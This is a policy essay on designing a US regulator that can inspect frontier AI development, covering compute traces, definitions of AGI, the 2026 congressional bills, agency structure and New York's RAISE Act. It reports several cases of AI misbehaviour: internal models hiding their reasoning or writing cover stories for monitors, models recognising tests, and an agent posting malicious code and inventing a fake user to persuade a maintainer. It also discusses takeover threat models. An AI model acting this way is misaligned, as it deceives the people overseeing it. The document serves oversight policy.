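# Building a regulatory agency that can inspect frontier AI development and identify who is trying to build AGI

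## What the agency would have to see, and why it is hard

A frontier AI regulator is a government body that oversees the companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a few exist. The European Union has its AI Office, New York has opened a register of large developers, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills for federal oversight. More ambitious proposals call for an agency that can inspect a model while a company is still developing it. Their supporters fear that some company will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that a takeover will follow, in which an AI system, or a small group using one, gains power that the rest of society cannot take back.

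The agency would have to determine who is building frontier AI systems, what a given system can do, and whether it is safe for the developer to continue. Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from the development process.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The longest and most expensive part of training is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and software corrects the weights after each wrong prediction. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide.

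Pre-training is hard to hide. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10^26 arithmetic operations as a rough first marker for frontier models. A chip of the 2023 generation sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would take about 29 days to finish a run of that size. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The chipmaker, the electricity company and the neighbours would all know that the cluster exists, but not what it is computing.

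In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the raw model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that human raters like or that a computer can check. Much of this consists of the model generating attempts, so on a power meter it would look much like serving customers. Some post-training is also very cheap. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite a case where this fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000.

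Then the company's own staff start to use the model, often well before the public can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday by mid-August 2026. The head of OpenAI's coding product wrote that early access to the company's Astra model had moved some plans forward by six months. The company releases the model last, if it releases it at all.

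| Stage | What an outsider could notice | What the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Chip orders, a large building, a grid connection, weeks of heavy power use | Training logs, data, the raw model |
| Post-training | Hiring, contracts with firms that supply human raters | Reward rules, test results, successive copies of the weights |
| Internal deployment | Very little, perhaps a quickening in what the company ships | Usage logs, lists of staff with access, incident records |
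| Release | The product, which anyone can test | The weights (unless the company publishes them), full records of use |

A model leaves the largest physical traces during training, before anyone knows what it will be able to do, and those traces shrink as its abilities become clear. A finished model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, not a 140-megawatt cluster.

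### Why an inspector cannot simply look for AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans." The working definition given above differs from both, covering systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

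These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose that 60% of an economy's wages pay for desk work and 40% for physical work, and that a system outperforms people at three quarters of the desk work and none of the physical work. It covers 45% of economically valuable work, so it falls short of the charter's definition. It also covers 75% of intellectual work, so it is AGI by the third definition. "Generally smarter" can't be calculated at all. The charter also leaves open whether to weigh work by wages, hours or number of tasks, and how long a system must run unaided to count as highly autonomous. A company could therefore choose the calculation that let it avoid the label or claim it. OpenAI has itself moved away from the term, putting less weight on AGI in its 2026 principles than in its 2018 charter, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

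An inspector who waited for AGI could also miss a system that is poor at most jobs but very good at breaking into computers, deceiving its overseers or doing AI research. So the agency would have to look for particular abilities, and for the chips, people and money that tend to produce them.

### Takeover by a system, and by people using one

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human ratings, defined AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A program that copied itself across thousands of servers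 might count as loss of control but be too weak to count as takeover.

A takeover by people requires no technical failure. A chief executive, or a few officials, could have sole access to a model that does the work of thousands of hackers, analysts and lobbyists and never refuses an order. Perfect obedience removes the danger of a system with its own goals, but it is also what these people would need to take over. In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and it repeats the concern in *built for broad benefit*.

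To assess the risk of takeover by an AI system, inspectors would examine the model's behaviour and the strength of the company's security. For takeover by people, the useful records are the routine ones showing who has access to the model, who can change its instructions, and what its heaviest internal users do with it. A measure against one danger can worsen the other. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). That would keep the models from criminals, but only a few hundred or a few thousand insiders would have access to them.

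### The developers hold the evidence

Outsiders have had one unusually close look at a frontier developer. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal performance data and staffing figures and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

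The public is allowed to read even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is fair, but readers cannot check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company and a well-informed outsider could therefore look at much the same material and disagree about whether a warning was due.

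METR was there by invitation. An agency without legal powers would be in the same position or a worse one, and it might not know which systems to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel."

Testing the public products does not get around this. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the debates over unreleased models and described models at both companies far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Using a METR chart, Brinton estimates in *If it's not safe for the public* that the gap averaged about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This is one person's reading of one chart for one company, but it is consistent with the employees'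 accounts that the unreleased models are more capable.

Even an inspector with full access could be misled. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

Inspection can also be slower than development. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, while METR's study took 11 weeks. The comparison is rough, since METR was studying a company's research and not a single model, but a team that spent 11 weeks on each of those four models, one after another, would need about ten months. Legislation takes longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. One response is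 to slow the developers down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. A study as long as METR's, which took 77 days, would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes also requiring that the public have the model during the wait.

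### Where the idea came from

Proposals for an inspectorate took their present shape in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post about AI far more capable than AGI. They wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. The new agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, limit how widely developers could deploy a system, and set security requirements. They thought that tracking chips and energy use would make this feasible, and that companies could begin adopting the agency's requirements voluntarily and individual countries could follow. They wanted no licences or audits for projects below the threshold.

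Anderljung and colleagues made the longer argument in July. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and an authority that could investigate sites and punish violations, with licensing as a possible further step for the riskiest work. They already recognized that rules that covered only release might come too late, because companies use models internally first. Some of the 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which invites suspicion, but the group openly acknowledged the costs of regulation. It warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that an agency without enough expertise may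 end up serving the companies it oversees.

### Whether the risk justifies an agency

Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, as Semafor noted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), but he no longer does. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In Toronto he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A constant 10% annual risk compounds to about 27% over three years, so the coin-flip estimate assumes faster development, a rising annual risk, or both.

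Christiano's reasons matter more than the numbers. Training rewards a model for a high score, and a capable model may find ways to score well that nobody intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example from a UK government safety evaluation, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who spoke at the same event as Christiano, compared human supervision of a much smarter system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development sharply, which they cannot do without knowing who is developing what.

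Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however well a model performs in tests. They think power over the world depends on access and permission as well as intelligence, and that companies can limit access and permission with familiar tools such as monitoring, fail-safes and restricted privileges. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. In a 2024 essay they had argued that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy because no past cases or tested theory support them, an objection that applies fully to Christiano's 10%.

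The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they relied on material published before December 2025. Creating the fake user is the kind of behaviour that Christiano's theory predicts, and it weakens the claim that the danger is purely hypothetical. But deceiving one maintainer is far short of commanding something like the US military, and no experiment shows whether a system that can do the first could come to do the second.

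In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting bind for lawmakers, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. They propose collecting evidence first, and on this the two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that research and observation could resolve the uncertainty about speculative risks, and they favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. Much of what anyone would need to observe is inside the companies. The camps disagree more about licences and halts, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile.

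## Choosing the agency's mandate and its place in government

An AI regulator could issue licences, keep officials inside AI companies, or just collect reports. Its place in government will also affect how much its decisions count. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills that combine these choices in several ways. None is law, but they are specific enough to compare.

### Reporting, supervision and licensing

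Under a reporting duty, a developer registers with the agency, publishes its safety policy and tells officials about serious incidents, but it needs nobody's approval. Supervision goes further, giving officials broad and continuing access to named companies and the standing to press for changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest ones year-round, and most of the examiners' findings stay confidential. Under licensing, a developer may not train, use or release a model until the agency approves.

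The difference between licensing and reporting or supervision matters most when the agency does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff or undecided. A developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to reporting or supervision can go ahead. Licensing therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds nearly all the evidence, and I think this is the strongest argument for it.

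But the agency needs some basis for approving a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of outside verification concedes that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe." A licensing office in that position must either refuse nearly everything or approve models on evidence it knows to be weak. If it never refuses a license and its conditions repeat the company's own safety policy, it is probably approving models on weak evidence.

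Failures in reporting are harder to notice, because the company decides what to look for. Suppose three developers with similar models report 40, 35 and 2 incidents in a year. The third may be safer, but it probably searched less thoroughly, and officials who only read reports cannot tell which.

Supervisors may find serious problems and then fail to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. An AI agency could watch for the same problem by publishing the number and age of its open findings, without naming the companies.

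For takeover risk, the most useful time to require a licence is at the start of substantial internal use. Approval only at release comes too late to cover internal use, as Anderljung and colleagues recognised, and it gives developers a reason to keep a model for themselves. If approval is required before training, the regulator has to decide without being able to test the finished model.

A sensible first mandate would require every frontier developer to register, place the few largest under supervision, and give the agency power to halt dangerous work. Congress could add licences as the tests improve. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of the danger might reasonably want licences at once, even with poor tests, because slowing developers down would itself improve safety. Someone closer to Narayanan and Kapoor would see that delay as harmful, with no proven benefit.

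### The bills of 2026

The current proposals grew out of a broader one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered model safety and the workforce, and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

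Reaction to the draft centered on that three-year block, known as preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption clause. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that would take away state protections and defer to federal testing frameworks that did not yet exist (Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*).

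Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. This version tied a developer's duties to its size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

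By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds a fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, which starts from a different premise.

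| Proposal | Central requirement | Who examines the models | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government safety standards, with possible limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Department |
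| Superintelligence ban (Sanders) | A permanent ban on superintelligence | The new department | A Cabinet-level Department of AI |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government approves to examine developers. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope that steady demand will turn a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, into an industry. One endorsement collected by Capitol Releases praises the bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" rather than "micromanaging model development." But without a binding federal standard, a verifier has little to measure a company against except the company's own commitments. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), but the revised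 FRONTIER Act would not meet that request.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is a true licensing bill, though Hashim and colleagues point out that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that in June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. It also reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. These episodes weaken the claim that licensing would be untested, since American developers already face something like it, but without the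 published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, but most of the dangers described earlier arise before then. The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

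The proposal's sponsors include a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and Don Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The draft's largest defect is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill at the end of June 2027, the main duties would begin at the end of December 2028. In November 2026, Christiano thought a takeover within 36 months might be as likely as not, and about 25 of those months would have passed before the main duties began. A staged start would be better. Registration and incident reporting need little new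 science and could begin within 90 days. Officials could start visiting companies soon afterwards and use what they learned to write the standards.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond AGI, and create a department to police the industry. Under a ban, the agency would not have to decide how safe is safe enough, but it would still have to define superintelligence. That is harder than defining AGI, because inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. In practice, the agency would need to forbid something inspectors could observe, such as a training run above a certain size or AI research without human direction.

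Other proposals combine the same elements differently. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, write the standards, while government and outside testers would share "continuous" testing. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that national security officials might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. This division seems sensible, since officials can handle classified weapons information and much of the research on deception has come from outside government. A September draft from separate Senate negotiations combined a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would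 have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Getting any of this through Congress will be hard. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

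### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Incumbents often favour licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023. A company that already has lawyers and a safety team can absorb rules that would put a smaller rival out of business. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress included a warning that new requirements should not "bar new entrants."

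The harm to competition depends on where the duties begin. The 10^26-operation training run described earlier occupies 100,000 chips for about 29 days, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it costs about $139 million. Compliance costs of $15 million would add 11%, which is a burden but unlikely to decide whether a new company enters the market. For a company spending $5 million to adapt an existing model, the same $15 million would be three times the whole budget. A licensing rule therefore does limited damage to competition if it is confined to the frontier, but could do a great deal if it reaches ordinary developers. However, cheap methods such as distillation can let small developers build models with dangerous abilities, so exempting everyone below a cost threshold could leave some of those models unlicensed.

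Limits on pace can keep rivals from catching up with the leading developer, a problem that has received less attention. Suppose the leader scores 60 on a capability index and its nearest rival scores 50. If the agency lets each improve by no more than five points a year, the rival can never catch up while the leader uses its full allowance. A common ceiling of 65 would slow the leader and let the rival draw level. The SAFE AI draft's language about a "rate of growth" would permit an annual limit, and an agency that set one could unintentionally preserve the current ranking of developers.

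### Would it be too slow?

A licensing team that needs 30 days to review a model can complete about 12 reviews a year. If five developers each submit four models annually, two teams are enough. But at Google DeepMind's pace in the autumn of 2026, four models in seven weeks, each developer would submit about 30 a year, and the office would need 13 teams to handle roughly 150 applications. The assumption is extreme, because many new versions differ little from the last, but it shows how much the workload depends on when a changed model counts as a new one. Requiring a licence for every update would make the queue grow quickly, while exempting all updates would let a company license a weak model and improve it afterwards.

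Supervision works better for this because officials who already know a company's systems can spend little time on a minor update and concentrate on a surprising jump in ability. They can also begin a review without waiting for an application.

Setting up an agency takes time too. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with powers and staff from several existing regulators. It could not supervise non-bank lenders until it had a director in January 2012, 18 months after the law passed. The SAFE AI draft has about the same delay, so its sponsors' timetable is not unrealistic. But much of the bureau's delay came from a political fight over its director, and a statute could reduce that risk by letting an acting head use every power from the first day.

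### An existing department, and the lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission

A unit in an existing department can start fastest because it inherits offices, lawyers and security clearances. The Commerce Department also has CAISI, whose staff already test models, which probably explains why all three leading bills would put the unit in Commerce.

Commerce also exists to promote American business. When the department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it said the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government and would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official with those duties may hesitate to stop the country's most successful exporter.

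The US Atomic Energy Commission had a starker version of this conflict. Under a 1954 law, it developed nuclear technology, encouraged private companies to build reactors, and judged whether those reactors were safe. The same commissioners oversaw both the promoters and the safety staff. In long hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission and its national laboratories raised doubts about the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor core, and critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to keep construction moving.

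Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion. Both opened in January 1975. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy two years later.

The split did not solve the problem immediately. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, and that its organisation and attitudes left it unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old agency. Later critics said it was too cautious. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that, but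 an agency that answers only for accidents also has little reason to care about the benefits it prevents. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to add efficiency to its mission.

For AI, this history favours separating the people who can halt a model from the people who promote AI exports, even if both stay in the same department at first. The head of the inspection unit should report directly to the secretary and send findings to Congress without clearance from trade officials. Moving the unit to the Department of Energy would not remove the conflict, because since November 2025 that department has run the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Energy does have laboratories with experience of secret and dangerous work, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push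 federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the department to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the plan could include licensing or a new agency. Congress could therefore place oversight in an existing department temporarily, provided that missing the deadline had real consequences.

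### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress designed independent commissions to limit the president's control over regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five seats, of which one party may hold at most three. Members serve staggered seven-year terms, and by statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A September 2026 proposal would have made the FTC enforce disclosure rules for AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

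*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns whether Congress may protect commissioners in this way. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without citing any of the statutory grounds for removal. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's protections. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let the removal stand while it considered the case, and agreed to decide whether to overrule the 1935 decision. At oral argument that December, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president's position.

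Anyone drafting an AI bill should therefore assume that a president can fire the agency's leaders at will. This changes little for a unit in the Commerce Department, since the president can already dismiss the secretary. It would weaken a commission much more, because although members with different views could still make decisions together and publish their votes, a president could remove the dissenters and leave their seats empty.

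Presidential control is a particular worry for an agency meant to detect takeovers, because the small group seizing power might include senior officials. A president who controls the inspectors could order them to ignore a favoured company or to pass along what they learn about its competitors. Congress can reduce this risk without restricting the president's power to remove the agency's leaders. It can require written reasons whenever the agency starts or abandons an order to halt, and give congressional committees direct access to inspection findings. It can also leave strong state regulators in place, since a president cannot fire state officials. That is a better argument against federal preemption than the usual one, that states can experiment with different rules, although companies would have to answer to several regulators.

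A Cabinet department of the kind Sanders proposes would be no more independent than Commerce, but it would have a larger budget and a secretary with no other industry to look after. It would take the longest to build.

### An industry-funded body on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public must generally join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, examines members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

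Under Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Industry would fund the body, and independent members would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Press reports describe a similar plan at the US Treasury. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with its own power to block unsafe models.

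A private body can attract talent more easily than a government agency because it can pay salaries closer to those of the companies it examines and hire without the civil service's delays. Because participation would be voluntary at first, it could also develop tests before any company's business depended on the results.

However, FINRA works under conditions that don't exist in AI. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so the average member pays about 0.03% of its costs. If five AI developers shared a $200 million budget equally, each would provide 20%, and a threat to withhold payment would be serious. Compulsory fees set by the government would reduce this risk. The SEC also oversees FINRA, and nobody has yet created an equivalent overseer for AI. The record of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why one is needed. In 1996 the SEC censured the association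 for failing to police dealers who coordinated prices on the Nasdaq market, and found that those dealers had too much influence over it.

Courts also limit what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm in an expedited proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without public oversight. A private AI body that could bar models from the market would face the same challenge. It could run tests and recommend a halt, but a public official should sign the order.

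The timing of Hassabis's tests is another weakness. Like MONITOR, they come before release rather than before internal use, and the 30-day window is less than half as long as METR's 77-day study of Anthropic. An industry body could be a good testing contractor for a public agency, but it is less convincing as the agency itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debates, the White House has set up its own body, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

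Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and other incidents. At its first meeting the group also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate reporting incidents late, but the accord chief executives signed in September is only "morally binding," in Trump's phrase.

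The Force has no power to make rules, because a president cannot give a task force regulatory authority that Congress has not granted. Its influence comes from its members and the departments they represent. After the export-control order against Anthropic, a developer would be unwise to treat a White House request as optional. Working without regulatory authority from Congress lets the Force act quickly, but it also means that companies must guess what will satisfy it and that the next president can abolish it.

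Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the Force's most concrete demand so far is for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Developers had less than five weeks' notice, and only a few small organisations do this work well. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor to answer a narrow question with little access. To prevent that, the Force would have to specify which internal models the auditor may test and require the auditor to send its findings to the government as well as the client.

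## Deciding who must register

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) compares registering frontier models to the way governments already register companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. She calls the benefit "legibility", meaning that officials can see who is doing something before they decide whether to regulate it.

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models in July 2023. To register, developers would disclose how much computation and data they had used, how many weights the model had, where the data came from, which safety tests they had run and what they knew about the model's abilities and dangers. They would not have to pass any test, and only the government would read the filings. The three set the threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, because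 they thought officials knew least about models beyond that point, though they did not claim that danger began there.

Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a recruit may legally work. If the agency suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this power to suspend a registration an off-switch. It brings the register closer to licensing, because a company could start without approval but could not keep selling the model after a suspension. The off-switch works only through customers, so it would not stop a company from using its best model in-house. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should cover internal use.

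### The reporting order of 2023

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. As Hadfield notes, the order also called for the results of safety tests but did not specify which tests to run.

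Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A leading chip of that generation had an advertised peak of about 10^15, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 chips. This rule was useful because owners had to report a cluster before anyone knew what it would train.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. If a register needs to outlast the president who sets it up, Congress has to create it by statute.

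### New York's RAISE Act

New York has now written a register into law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's.

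The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets out the Act's two tests, one based on computation and the other on revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with all companies under common control, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a bank with that much revenue would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model.

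| Duty under the RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register by filing a disclosure statement | No | Yes |
| Help pay for the state's oversight office | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, including risks from internal use |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments |
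| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Penalties the attorney general can seek under the Act | None named | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |

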